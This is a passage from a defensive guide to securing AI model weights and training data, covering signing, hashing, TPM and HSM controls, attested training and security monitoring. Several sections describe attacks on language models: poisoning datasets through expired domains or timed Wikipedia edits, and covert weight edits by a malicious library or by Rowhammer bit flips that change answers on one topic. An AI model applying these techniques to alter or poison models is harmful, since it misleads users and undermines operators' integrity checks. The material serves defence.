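The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, offers a free tool for most of this procedure and a standard format for the result. The format, OMS, puts the hashes and the signature in one separate file, so the model's files stay unchanged. According to *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025), one signature can cover weights, configuration files, tokenizers and datasets. Nvidia signs each version of its published models in this format.

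Red Hat's *Model Transparency*, the documentation for a preview build of the tool, describes how to sign with a key in an HSM. The tool reaches the HSM through PKCS#11, and the operator supplies an address that names the device and the key. The key must be an elliptic-curve key of type P-256, P-384 or P-521. To verify, a server needs only a file containing the public key. The tool checks the signature, then hashes the files again and compares the results.

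Three details need attention:

- The HSM's PIN can go in the address itself or in a separate file. A file with restricted access is safer, because computers often save typed commands in a history.
- By default, the tool skips files that belong to the version-control program Git. The operator should make sure the serving program never reads a skipped file.
- When OpenSSF published the format, support for custom fields was still to come. The operator can put the release number in a small text file among the model's files, so that the signature covers it.

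The tool's default method needs no long-term key. The signer logs in with an account from a provider such as Google or GitHub, and a service called Sigstore issues a short-lived certificate and records the signing in a public log. A company can watch that log for signings it did not make. This method suits public models, but an operator with a private model may not want to publish when it signs releases. It can use an HSM key or run its own Sigstore service instead.

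OpenSSF recommends checking the signature when someone uploads a model to a sharing site, chooses it for deployment or uses it to build another model. The operator in the example should also check it every time the server starts, because an intruder could change the files after deployment.

### The cost of hashing 140 GB

A processor core that hashes 0.5 GB per second takes 280 seconds to hash 140 GB. SHA-256 processes a file in order, so extra cores cannot speed up the hashing of a single file. But if the 140 GB is split into 28 equal shards, 28 cores can hash one each and finish in 10 seconds, provided storage supplies 14 GB per second.

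The servers in the example download the model at 1.25 GB per second, so three cores can hash it as it arrives. Hashing then adds almost no time to the two-minute download.

Hashing can be slower. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) reports that hashing GPT2-XL, a model with 1.6 billion parameters, takes up to 26 seconds, depending on the hash function. If each parameter takes 4 bytes, that is about 0.25 GB per second, and at that rate one core would need more than nine minutes to hash the example model.

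Their system, Sentry, hashes the model on the GPU, the most common type of AI accelerator. It cuts the weights into 8 KB blocks, hashes many blocks at once and combines the results. On an Nvidia RTX A6000, it was up to 269 times as fast as an ordinary processor when using the hash function SHA-3, but only 1.1 to 30 times as fast when using SHA-256, for which processors have built-in instructions. The processor software in the comparison hashes a model sequentially, so an operator using 28 cores would get most of the SHA-256 gain.

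When Sentry signs a model, it copies the private key into GPU memory, where an HSM can't protect it. An operator who wants the speed of GPU hashing can compute the hashes on the GPU and send only the manifest to the HSM for signing.

In *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, a proposal from Intel, Spoczynski and Melara (2025) also move hashing to the GPU. They expect this to cut the time for a 100 GB model from minutes to seconds. The example operator would rarely notice the difference, because the download limits loading speed, as does the H100's encrypted connection when confidential computing is used. That connection carries about 4 GB per second, and eight CPU cores can hash at that speed.

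A better reason for Spoczynski and Melara's design is that the GPU checks the weights in the memory where it will use them, so an intruder cannot alter them unnoticed on the way from the processor. But the server still has to trust the program that reports the hash. They planned to use TDX Connect, an Intel technology for extending a TEE to accelerators, to prove that this program is genuine, but the technology was not yet available to them.

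### Stopping an old release from coming back

An old release still has a valid signature. If release 5 had a flaw that release 6 fixed, an intruder could put back the release 5 files and their manifest, and every hash would match.

A TPM can prevent this with a counter in its permanent storage that only goes up:

1. The signed manifest contains the release number.
2. Each server's TPM holds a counter set to the lowest release that the server may load.
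3. At start-up, the server reads the counter and refuses any manifest with a lower number.
4. Once release 6 works on all servers, the operator raises each counter from 5 to 6.

Deleting the counter does not help an intruder, because a TPM starts a new counter above the values of deleted ones. But an intruder who can raise the counter could make the current release look outdated and stop the server from loading it. The operator should require a separate password or signed approval to raise the counter.

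If release 6 is faulty, the operator can go back to release 5 only by signing its files again as release 7.

In the example, the broker can enforce the same rule centrally by refusing to unwrap the data keys of old releases. The counter matters most where a server must work without the broker, such as in a hospital without a network connection, because the TPM can enforce the rule itself. The operator seals the key for release 5 on the condition that the counter is no higher than 5. Once the counter reaches 6, the TPM never unseals that key again.

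### Hash trees for large datasets

A list of hashes works well for 28 shards, but a training dataset may have a billion records, which the training program reads in random order. Hashing the whole dataset to check one record would take far too long.

A hash tree, or Merkle tree, lets a program check one record without rehashing the whole dataset. For a dataset of eight records, a program hashes each record, then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which gives four hashes. Repeating this step gives two hashes, then one. The operator signs only the last hash, called the root. To check record 3, the training program needs three other hashes: that of record 4, the one covering records 1 and 2, and the one covering records 5 to 8. It hashes record 3, combines the result with these three hashes in the same order as before, and checks whether the final hash equals the signed root.

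Each doubling of the dataset adds only one hash to this check. For 2³⁰ records, or about 1.07 billion, the program needs 30 hashes, or 960 bytes. If the owner corrects one record, a program has to recompute only that record's hash and the 30 above it. The program should label each input as a record or a pair of hashes before hashing it, or an attacker could pass off a pair as a record.

Sentry uses a different method for datasets, called lattice hashing, which adds up the records' hashes so that their order does not matter. As a simplified example, suppose three records have the hashes 5, 11 and 8, and we add them modulo 16. The sum is 24, which is 8 modulo 16. To remove the second record, we subtract its hash, 11, from 8 and get −3, which is 13 modulo 16. This matches the sum of the two remaining hashes, 5 and 8. Real systems use much larger numbers, because with numbers this small anyone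 could find another set of records whose hashes add up to the same value.

The sum is convenient for shuffled data because the program just has to keep a running total. But the program can compare the total with the signed value only after reading the entire dataset, so if the check fails, the model has already trained on the altered records. With a hash tree, the program can detect an altered record before the model trains on it.

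### The May 2025 guidance on training data

On 23 May 2025, NSA, CISA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published advice on protecting the data behind AI systems. The version from the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) recommends hashing datasets to detect changes during storage and transfer. The original dataset should have a signature, and whoever changes the data should sign the new version.

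The agencies also want a signed, append-only record of where data came from and how it changed. A permanent change, such as cropping an image, becomes a new entry instead of overwriting the old one. Before each training run, the operator should verify the database's certificate. If the check fails, the agencies advise stopping the training and auditing the whole database.

The guidance calls for quantum-resistant signatures, but the OpenSSF tool accepts only elliptic-curve keys from an HSM, and these are not quantum-resistant. Switching is less urgent for signatures than for encryption because recording a signature today does not help a future attacker, who would have to forge a new one while servers still trust the old key. The operator can re-sign its archived manifests with ML-DSA before such forgery becomes possible.

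Hashes work well against one attack that the guidance describes. Some large image datasets are only lists of web addresses, some of them on expired domains. An attacker can buy those domains and change the images. For many datasets, an attacker can buy enough domains for effective poisoning with about $1,000, and for COYO-700M, as little as $60 may be enough. If the list includes a hash of each image, anyone who downloads the images can discard every one that has changed.

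Hashes do not protect against another attack described in the guidance. Wikipedia publishes copies of its pages twice a month at known times, so an attacker can make false edits just before a copy and leave editors no time to remove them. The published copy then contains the false text, and its hash still matches. Researchers estimated that an attacker could poison up to 6.5 percent of Wikipedia this way. The agencies suggest making copies at random times and using only copies that a trusted party has checked.

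### Tying a model to its data and code

Signatures on a dataset and a model do not show that the model was trained on that dataset. An engineer could train on other data and sign the result. To show that it was, the training machine itself has to produce evidence that links the data, the code and the finished model.

Mithril Security's AICert uses a TPM to let a buyer check which inputs went into a model. The training machine records hashes of its start-up software, training code and data in the TPM's platform configuration registers, and the TPM signs them along with the hash of the finished weights. But a TPM does not isolate memory, so an administrator who altered the data after the machine hashed it could still get a valid signature.

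PAL*M (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) uses a TEE to prevent that. Its prototype runs the training program in an Intel TDX virtual machine with an Nvidia H100 GPU. The program hashes the dataset, the training settings, the model's design, the tokenizer and the trained model. TDX signs these hashes together with a measurement of the virtual machine, and the evidence also covers the GPU. A regulator can check the evidence without seeing the data or the weights.

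A large dataset stays on a disk that the host controls, so the host could change a record after it is checked but before it is used. PAL\*M therefore hashes each record as the program reads it and combines the hashes by multiplication, so the program can read the records in any order. Each hash also includes the record's position, to detect a host that returns the wrong record.

Chantasantitam and colleagues put the overhead below 11 percent for common operations. They calculate it as a share of the total time, including the time PAL\*M adds. The percentages in the table are higher because they are relative to the time the same TDX machine needed without PAL\*M.

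| Operation | Without PAL\*M | With PAL\*M | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training GPT-2, data on disk | 401 min | 425 min | 6% |
| Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B, data on disk | 258 min | 262 min | 1% |
| Testing Llama-3.1-8B on exam questions, data on disk | 7.8 min | 8.8 min | 13% |
| Chat sessions with Llama-3.1-8B, 50 prompts | 227 s | 256 s | 13% |
| Preparing 1% of a book dataset, data on disk | 236 s | 379 s | 60% |
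| Separate single prompts to Llama-3.1-8B | 15 s | 43 s | 198% |

The overhead is nearly constant at about 2.4 milliseconds per record, so it matters most when the program does little else with each record. For a billion records, it would total about 28 days on one core, though the work can be split across many cores. If the dataset fits in protected memory, the program can hash it once, which reduces the training overhead to 0.014 percent.

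The experiment trained a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters on one GPU. Training a 70-billion-parameter model takes many machines, a case Chantasantitam and colleagues leave to future work. They also exclude physical attacks, so someone who can fit a DDRop interposer to the training server could forge the evidence.

### Sound data and entitled signers

A valid signature does not rule out poisoned training data, or damage an insider did to the model before the operator signed it. Gan and Ghodsi cite an intern at ByteDance who sabotaged the company's internal models. Evidence from PAL\*M would help investigators identify which data and settings produced such a model, but someone still has to test how it behaves.

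A signature also does not show that the signer had the right to approve the release. An HSM signs anything submitted through a valid login, as DigiNotar found. The operator should require two people to approve each signing. Each should compute the manifest's hash on their own machine, because they cannot tell what they are approving from the 32-byte hash alone.

Servers also need to check that a signature comes from the expected signer. In 2023, Mithril Security edited a public model to give a false answer about the first Moon landing, then uploaded it under a misspelling of the original developer's name. A server that accepted any valid signature would have accepted the edited model if Mithril had signed it. The operator's servers should accept signatures from only one specified key for each model.

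### Changing weights in memory

The manifest describes the weights as they were when loaded, and an attacker may be able to change them afterward. Rowhammer is a way to do this without write access. Memory chips store bits as electric charges in closely packed rows, and repeatedly reading one row can make charge leak from its neighbours until some of their bits flip.

Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, were the first to do this to the memory of an Nvidia GPU, an RTX A6000, flipping eight bits across four sections. In their test, the attacker was an ordinary user who shared the GPU with the victim and moved the victim's weights onto a weak spot. Flipping the first exponent bit of one weight, as in the 0.5 example, cut one model's image-recognition accuracy from 80 percent to 0.1 percent. All five models they tested fell below 1 percent.

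In October 2026, Stojaczyk and Tinoco of the security company Stealthium changed weights through software instead. They wrote a malicious library that the serving program imports along with its normal libraries. When the program prepares the model to answer questions, the library edits one matrix of weights in GPU memory. In their demonstration, a small model then gave a different answer about the Moon landing, but the model file on disk did not change.

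The library uses a research technique from 2022 called rank-one model editing. It replaces a matrix W with W + uvᵀ, where u and v are lists of numbers. For an input x, the result changes from Wx to

Wx + u(v · x).

The attacker chooses v so that v · x is large for one topic and close to zero for others. The model then gives a wrong answer on that topic and behaves normally elsewhere, so general quality tests are unlikely to reveal the edit.

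A manifest of model files would not detect this library. The broker's check of the server image can detect it, unless the library was already malicious when the operator approved the image. Stojaczyk and Tinoco list recent examples of malicious libraries, including two versions of the package lightning that, in April 2026, began stealing passwords and other credentials when imported. The operator should pin every library to an exact version and review updates before approving an image.

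### Error-correcting memory

Error-correcting memory stores extra bits with the data. On the A6000, one extra byte for every 16 bytes lets the GPU repair a single flipped bit and detect two. Error correction fixed every flip that GPUHammer produced, but it reduces speed by up to 10 percent and takes up 6.25 percent of memory. Nvidia recommended switching it on.

A stronger attack defeated this protection in August 2026. In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) found that the memory's built-in defence against Rowhammer acts less often than earlier researchers had assumed. They timed their reads to avoid this defence, which let them read the rows next to their target far more often. This produced about 114,000 bit flips per GB on an A6000 with error correction off, compared with 16 for GPUHammer.

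With that many flips, two or three sometimes fall within the same 16 bytes. Three flips can look like a single flip of a different bit, so the GPU "repairs" the wrong bit and keeps using corrupted data. With error correction on, the A6000 had about one detected but unrepairable error per hour, each of which stopped every program on the GPU. The researchers also used the flips to take full control of the host computer.

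Lin and colleagues used GPUThor to flip bits on four types of card, but they could turn on error correction only on the A6000, because the others were rented. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* nevertheless reports that the attack beat error correction on all four. The researchers found no flips on the cards they tested that use HBM, the type of memory in the H100. The operator in the example is therefore at much lower risk, especially if it does not share its accelerators with other customers. It should leave error correction on, because even GPUThor needs far more effort when it is on.

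Counts of corrected errors can reveal an attack, but not reliably. Lin and colleagues found that the GPU's counter largely stops rising after a few thousand errors, and that the GPU does not retire a damaged row of memory when it corrects an error wrongly.

### Hashing the weights again while they run

The serving program can also hash the weights in GPU memory at intervals and compare the hashes with earlier ones. An example command from Spoczynski and Melara does this every 30 seconds. The program often rearranges weights when it loads them, for instance to split them between two accelerators, so hashes of the weights in memory may not match those in the manifest. It should therefore record a second set of hashes immediately after loading the verified files.

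Hashing a random sample is cheaper and catches large edits. The example model consists of about 17 million blocks of 8 KB. Suppose an attacker edits a matrix of 470 MB, which is a realistic size for a model like this and fills about 57,000 blocks, or 0.34 percent. If the program checks 2,000 random blocks, the chance of missing the edit is

(1 − 0.0034)²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.001.

That check covers only 16 MB. But a single flipped bit changes only one of the 17 million blocks, so the same sample would miss it more than 99.9 percent of the time. Detecting it reliably requires hashing all 140 GB.

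Neither method catches an attacker who changes the weights and restores them between two checks. An intruder who controls the serving program can also make it report the old hashes. The malicious library in the October demonstration ran inside that program, so a more careful version could have faked the hashes this way. Any edit made before the program records its second set of hashes becomes part of the reference. Periodic hashing is therefore most useful against memory faults and attackers who can reach the GPU but not the serving program.

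### Testing with one changed byte

The test in the encryption section changed a bit of an encrypted shard, which the AES-GCM tag should catch. To test the manifest, the altered shard needs a valid tag. The operator should use a test release with its own keys:

1. Start a server with the unaltered release and confirm that it loads.
2. Decrypt one shard, change a single byte in the middle, and encrypt it again with a valid tag.
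3. Restart the server. It should decrypt the shard without an error, find that the hash does not match, name the shard in its log and refuse to load the model.
4. Send the server a prompt. It should not answer, even from an older copy of the model.
5. Restore the original shard and confirm that the server loads it again.

The tester should then repeat the test with a changed tokenizer, an extra file, a missing signature, a manifest signed with another key, and the complete files of an older release. The server should refuse all of them. To test periodic hashing, the tester changes one weight in the memory of a running test server and measures how long the program takes to report the change.

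## Sending hardware alerts to security monitoring

An intruder whose altered server fails the broker's check can try another way in unless someone notices the first attempt. The operator therefore sends the records from its HSMs, key broker and TPM verifier to a security information and event management (SIEM) system, which collects logs from many machines, matches related events and passes the suspicious ones to an analyst.

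### What each device can report

| Source | Signal | Possible attack | Common innocent cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| HSM | Case opened | Physical tampering | Maintenance |
| HSM | Temperature or voltage out of range | An attempt to cause errors that reveal a key | A failed fan or power supply |
| HSM | Failed login | Guessed or outdated stolen credentials | A mistyped or expired password |
| HSM | New user or changed key attributes | Preparation for using or exporting a key | A planned change |
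| HSM | Use of a key | Theft of data keys | A server starting |
| Verifier | Changed PCR | Altered boot software | An update |
| Verifier | Invalid quote | Forged or replayed evidence | A replaced motherboard |
| Verifier | No quote | An intruder has stopped the reporting program | A crash or network fault |
| Operating system | TPM lockout after wrong PINs | Guessing | A forgotten PIN |

A TPM only answers commands, so alerts about it come from the verifier or the server's operating system. The 200 serving machines don't use PINs, so a lockout on one of them would mean some program is guessing at the TPM's secrets.

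Key use is the most valuable HSM signal for protecting a model, but HSMs often don't log it by default. According to Entrust's *Audit Logging*, an nShield HSM logs encryption and decryption only for keys with the LogKeyUsage setting, which the operator should switch on when creating the wrapping key. The operator also has to choose audit logging when first setting up the HSM's security configuration, because it can't be added later.

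Only an auditor account can choose which events Thales's Luna HSMs log, and Thales's *Audit Logging Overview* notes that this account is disabled by default. The auditor can log every use of a key or only the first. Logging only the first use is unsuitable here because a thief's requests would probably come later.

The auditor also has to pick the right log category. An "unwrap" in the example is an ordinary decryption, because the data key has to leave the HSM. Thales' *Audit Log Categories and HSM Events* lists the formal unwrap command under key management and decryption under symmetric key usage. An auditor who logged only key management would see no entries when a server starts.

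According to AWS (2018), the CloudHSM log covers management commands, such as creating and deleting keys. The operator should check whether it also records decryptions. If it doesn't, the broker has to keep the only record of who received data keys.

### One failed boot check, from server to analyst

Suppose the operator rents server 17 from Google Cloud, and the server restarts at 03:12 with an altered kernel. The alert would travel like this:

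1. The server's virtual TPM records the start-up in its PCRs.
2. Google compares the PCRs with a baseline, which originally comes from the image used to create the server. It checks early boot (the firmware) and late boot (from the boot loader onward) separately.
3. The altered kernel fails the late check. Google writes an entry called lateBootReportEvent to its logging service, with the field policyEvaluationPassed set to false.
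4. A filter that the operator has set up copies the entry to a message queue.
5. The queue delivers the entry to the SIEM and to a small program that can stop the server.
6. The SIEM finds no planned update for server 17, and finds that the key broker refused it at 03:13. It combines these facts into one alert and contacts the analyst on duty.
7. The analyst compares the new PCR values with the baseline to see which part of the boot software changed.

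The analyst needs to match values by PCR number rather than by position in the entry. Google Cloud warns that item 3 in the new values and item 2 in the baseline can both be PCR 7.

Google Cloud's *Automating responses to integrity validation failures* includes sample code for steps 4 and 5 that shuts down any server that fails integrity validation. The code targets Python 3.7, which no longer gets security fixes, so it is more useful as a design than as code to copy. The server has already started by the time the program shuts it down. Until then, the broker protects the model by refusing to release the data keys.

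Someone with the right permission can tell Google to adopt a server's current state as its new baseline, and an altered kernel would then pass the integrity check. The operator should give this permission to very few people and send an alert whenever anyone uses it.

### Collecting logs from a cloud HSM

AWS sends CloudHSM logs to its log service, CloudWatch, and the customer can't turn this off, according to AWS's *How HSM audit logging works*. An intruder who steals an HSM administrator's login therefore can't use it to stop the logging. An intruder who controls the whole AWS account might still delete the delivered logs, so the operator should forward them to a system outside the account. AWS has described how to forward them from CloudWatch to Splunk, a SIEM product.

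Each HSM in a cluster keeps its own log with its own sequence numbers, so the SIEM should look for missing numbers separately for each device. When someone creates a key, one HSM records the creation and the others record receiving a copy. The SIEM should treat these entries as one event.

The AWS (2025) monitoring guide recommends alarms for new users, deleted users and failed logins. It sets the threshold for failed logins at two, to avoid tiring analysts with alerts about typing errors. In the example, only the brokers log in routinely, and they use stored credentials, so even one failed login on their account should trigger an alert.

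The guide also recommends an alert when someone deletes an HSM or copies a backup to another region. Someone with a copied backup and a valid login could set up a second cluster containing the wrapping key. AWS records deletions and backup copies in its account activity log rather than in the HSM's log, so they need a separate rule.

With Thales's Luna Cloud HSM, by contrast, the customer has to request the logs. If the customer requests them every five minutes, a theft can go unseen for that long. Thales's *Service Audit Logs* says that commands from the same second may appear out of order. An HSM can decrypt all 28 data keys within a second, so rules shouldn't depend on the order of the commands.

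### Continuous attestation with Keylime

Google's check runs once each time a server starts, but an intruder may arrive weeks later. Keylime, an open-source verifier, keeps checking servers while they run. An agent program on each server collects TPM quotes and event logs for the verifier, which runs on another machine. Keylime covers programs that start after the kernel by using IMA, the Linux feature that records them in PCR 10.

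According to Keylime's *Configuration*, the verifier requests a quote from each server every two seconds by default, or 100 quotes per second for 200 servers. A TPM that took half a second to sign each quote would be busy a quarter of the time, so the operator may prefer a longer interval.

In *Supporting Security Sensitive Tenants in a Bare-Metal Cloud* (2019), Keylime detected unapproved software in under one second. It then triggered the other servers to drop their encrypted connections to the compromised one, and the whole process took about three seconds. In that time, an intruder on a 10-gigabit link could send 3.75 GB, which is less than one shard.

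Three of the default settings need attention:

- The boot policy is "accept-all", so the verifier approves any boot record until the operator supplies a real policy.
- The verifier evaluates the boot record "once" rather than at every check. The operator should test that restarting a server triggers a new evaluation.
- Failure notices go only to other agents, and the address for sending them elsewhere is empty. The SIEM receives nothing until the operator turns on web notifications and fills in its address. Current versions also require an encrypted connection, according to Red Hat's *keylime does not require TLS between verifier and revocation notification webhook*.

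The verifier signs the notices it sends to other agents, and each healthy server can respond by blocking the failed one. Keylime cautions against relying on the failed server to act on a notice, because an intruder may control that server.

Keylime can also miss attacks. *PRA-TLS* (2026) summarises experiments by Ruffin and colleagues, who found five weaknesses that let attackers evade IMA. Unexpected operating system updates also made healthy servers fail checks. Automatically generated policies reduce these problems, but a run of successful checks is still weaker evidence than a failed check.

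### Noticing when a server goes silent

An intruder who expects to fail the next check may stop the agent. By default, Keylime retries five times and allows up to 60 seconds for each request. If the first retry comes after two seconds and the wait doubles each time, the waits total 62 seconds. If all six attempts also run to the 60-second limit, the verifier takes about seven minutes to give up. An intruder could send the whole model more than three times in that period.

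The operator should therefore have the SIEM regularly query the verifier for the time of each server's last successful check, and alert if that was more than, say, 30 seconds ago. The SIEM should compare times instead of relying on the status field. In a sample reply in Keylime's documentation with a maximum interval of ten seconds, the status is "PASS" even though the last successful check was 120 seconds older than the last quote.

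Keylime also has a push mode, in which the agent contacts the verifier. This suits the hospital from the earlier example, whose firewall may block incoming requests. Keylime's *Push-Model Attestation* describes a timeout of five intervals, or ten seconds by default, after which the verifier rejects the server's evidence until the agent registers again or an administrator reactivates it. An operator with an unreliable connection to the hospital should lengthen the interval. Push mode is still experimental. One verifier can't use both modes at once, so the hospital needs a separate one.

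| Signal | How it reaches the operator | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| CloudHSM log entry | AWS pushes it | Near real time, plus any period over which an alarm counts events |
| Luna Cloud HSM log entry | The operator polls for it | Up to the polling interval |
| Google boot check | Google pushes it | Once per start; Google gives no figure |
| Failed Keylime check | The verifier polls the server, then pushes a notice | About three seconds with default settings |
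| Silent server, Keylime's normal mode | The SIEM polls the verifier | About 30 seconds with the rule above, plus the polling interval |
| Silent server, Keylime's push mode | The verifier times out, and the SIEM polls it | Ten seconds by default, plus the polling interval |

### False alarms after updates

Updates change PCRs, so a verifier that doesn't yet have the new reference values will flag an updated server as compromised. If 200 servers are each updated 12 times a year, the operator should expect 2,400 legitimate PCR changes. If 2 percent of those changes reach the verifier before their reference values do, it will raise 48 false alarms a year, or nearly one a week.

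That is manageable for an analyst, but real attacks are much rarer. If the operator suffers one malicious change to its boot software every ten years, there will be 480 false alarms for each true one. Analysts will start to assume that the next alarm is caused by another late reference value.

Muting the alarms during updates is dangerous. With twelve two-hour updates a year, an intruder gets 24 hours in which to restart a server with altered software without setting off an alarm, often on dates that many employees know. The altered server would still fail the check after the update, but someone might dismiss the failure as a problem left over from the update.

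It is better to update one server first. Google Cloud recommends adding that server's measurements to a list of known good values before updating the rest. The first server should be a clean test machine, since an intruder on it could get a bad measurement approved. If this cuts late reference values from 2 percent to 0.1 percent, the operator will have about two false alarms a year. The alarms can stay on during the update because the verifier accepts only the specific new values.

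The type of policy also affects the number of alarms. Red Hat's *Configuring Keylime for measured boot attestation* includes a tool that generates a policy from a server's current state, but any kernel or system update will make the server fail that policy. The Keylime project recommends evaluating the boot event log instead of comparing fixed PCR values, so that a rule can check each component separately.

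### Why counting key requests misses a theft

A full restart causes 5,600 unwraps and a thief needs only 28, so an alarm set at 6,000 unwraps a day would miss the theft. An alarm set at 5,601 would give a false alarm whenever a server crashed during a full restart and had to start again.

An exact comparison with the number of server starts works better, but the operator still has to identify the extra request. The HSM's log isn't enough for this, because the broker makes every request with the same login. The broker's own log has to record which server made each request, from which network address, at what time and for which model release.

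The SIEM can then match each request against other records:

- For every unwrap in the HSM's log, the broker's log should show a request from a listed server. If it doesn't, someone may be using the broker's login from another program.
- For every request in the broker's log, a separate source should show that the server has just started. The controller used to manage the server remotely can supply this record.
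- The address should be the server's usual one, and the release should be the one it is supposed to run.

The SIEM should match data key requests against server start times. If server 17 requests 28 data keys at 14:20 but last started nine days ago, the SIEM should raise an alert, even on a day with thousands of legitimate requests. The machines' clocks have to agree to within a few seconds, or the matching will cause false alarms.

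These rules don't catch an intruder who waits for a genuine restart and copies the data keys from the server's memory, because all the records would be correct.

### Rules and responses

The operator should decide in advance how to respond to each alert. The four main responses differ greatly in how much harm they do if the alert is false. Blocking key release to one server matters only if that server restarts. Isolating a server removes half a percent of the operator's capacity. Disabling the wrapping key prevents any server that restarts from loading the model release that the key protects, and erasing the key can make that release permanently unrecoverable.

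| Alert | Automatic response | Decision for a person |
|---|---|---|
| A server has an unapproved measurement or an invalid quote | Block key release to it and isolate it | Whether to rebuild it |
| A server has not passed a check for 30 seconds | Block key release to it | Whether to isolate it |
| A server requests data keys without having restarted, or for the wrong release | Block key release to it and isolate it | Whether to replace the data keys |
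| The HSM logs an unwrap that the broker did not request | Disable the wrapping key | When to enable it again, with a new broker login |
| Someone adds an HSM user, changes a key's attributes or copies a backup without approval | Disable the wrapping key | Whether to move to a new key |
| An HSM reports an open case or an abnormal voltage, or its log has a gap | Switch to the spare HSM | Whether to inspect or replace the device |
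| Someone has stolen an HSM or a backup of the wrapping key | Disable the wrapping key | Whether to erase the remaining copies after moving to a new key |

Two people should approve any erasure after checking that a backup works or that nobody needs the release again. Erasure can also destroy evidence. Entrust warns that the owner of an erased nShield HSM may be unable to retrieve or verify any logs the HSM had not exported.

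Automatic isolation needs a limit. If an intruder found a way to make all 200 servers fail a check, the rules above would take the whole service offline. The operator could let the SIEM isolate up to ten servers an hour without approval and have it call a person immediately when it reaches that number. Blocking key release needs no limit because it doesn't interrupt running servers.

NSA recommends having a way to cut all incoming connections to a model in a major incident. The operator should have a person trigger this cutoff, because someone trying to disrupt the service would want to set it off.

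### How alerts fail

An intruder may delete evidence from the device that recorded it. CVE-2025-59696 allowed this for the tamper record on an nShield device, and an administrator on an ordinary server can usually delete its local logs. Each device should therefore send its events to a separate collector as they happen, and the people who administer the serving machines should have no account on that collector. Guo and Tomlinson describe a reference design for high-performance computing that runs auditing and monitoring in a management zone, apart from the machines that do the computing. The NSA also advises keeping logs in storage that nobody can alter.

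Logs can be altered on the way to the collector, so they should be signed. An nShield HSM numbers its records and signs them in groups with a key that stays inside the device. Changing a record invalidates the group's signature, and removing a record leaves a gap in the numbering. An abnormal shutdown can also cause a gap, so a gap is a reason to investigate but not proof of tampering.

If a device doesn't sign its logs, a program can chain the entries the way a PCR does, by hashing each one together with the previous value. If the program sends each new value to the collector, an intruder can't rewrite earlier entries without causing a mismatch with the values the collector holds.

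Signing and numbering log entries does not reveal that the newest ones are missing. If an intruder cuts the connection at 14:00, everything the collector received before then still has valid signatures and numbers. To detect the gap, a program can use a harmless test key in the HSM once a minute, and the SIEM can raise an alert if no matching entry arrives within two minutes. This test also detects a broken log filter, which is a more common problem than an intruder.

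Some alerts arrive too late to protect the keys. At 1,000 operations per second, an HSM decrypts 28 data keys in 0.028 seconds, whereas even Keylime takes a second or more to report a problem. After an alert, a person or an automated system can still isolate the server, which keeps the thief from copying the weights if it happens in time. But the broker itself should enforce any rule whose violation would be unacceptable. For example, it can refuse to give a second set of data keys to a server that hasn't restarted, instead of relying on the SIEM to detect the request afterward.

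Attackers can also use protective features to disrupt the service. If an HSM erases its keys whenever its case opens or its temperature goes out of range, anyone who can open the case or tamper with the cooling system can stop every server from restarting. The operator should leave the feature on and keep the spare HSM in a different room.

Logging has a similar weakness. If an nShield HSM loses its clock, for instance after a long time on battery power, it blocks every command it would have to log. With key-use logging on, that includes the decryptions servers need in order to start up. The operator should set up an alarm for a lost clock and practise restoring the clock.

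### A drill from staged event to blocked key

The drill measures how long a compromised server can still obtain data keys. It uses one serving machine, taken out of customer service, and a test release with its own wrapping key:

1. Synchronise the clocks on the server, verifier, SIEM, broker and HSM. Don't tell the analyst on duty when the drill will take place.
2. Have the server request the test release's data keys once a second, and confirm that it receives them. For the drill, switch off the rules that limit a server to one request per start.
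3. Run a harmless program that is not on the approved list, and write down the time. IMA should record the program in PCR 10.
4. Write down when the verifier reports the failure, when the alert reaches the SIEM, and when the analyst opens it.
5. Find the last request for which the broker released the data keys. The time between starting the program and that request is the result of the drill.
6. Confirm that the HSM logged no unwraps for the server after that point, and that the server can no longer send data to the internet.

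The time of the broker's last successful request is a better measure than the time the SIEM marks the server as blocked, because the broker may never carry out the SIEM's command. The drill may also show that the broker never stops releasing keys. This can happen if the broker checks only the boot PCRs, which the new program doesn't change, and nobody has connected it to Keylime's notices.

The operator should compare the result with how fast an intruder could copy the model. On a 10-gigabit link, an intruder could send at most about 6 GB of the 140 GB model if blocking and isolating the server takes five seconds, but all of it if that takes two minutes.

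The team should repeat the drill in three variations. In the first, it stops the agent instead of running an unapproved program, to test whether the agent's silence triggers an alarm. In the second, it disconnects the log collector, which should trigger a separate alert. In the third, it runs the original drill at night, just after a routine update, when the analyst is most likely to dismiss a real alarm.
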